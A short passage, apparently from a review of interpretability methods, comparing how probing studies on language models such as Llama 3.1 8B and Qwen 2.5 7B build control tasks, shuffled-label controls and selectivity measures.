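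*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* similarly controls for a state's position in a chain of reasoning. On a ranking score where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, its probes beat controls with labels shuffled within each position by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both studies base their controls on the shortcut that a probe could take in their own data, as Hewitt and Liang did with words.

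Wang and colleagues still use selectivity but advise caution where it is negative, as it is for the two of their tasks that depend most on sentence structure. Researchers also still use description length, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). Datta and colleagues replace the control task with a type-disjoint split.
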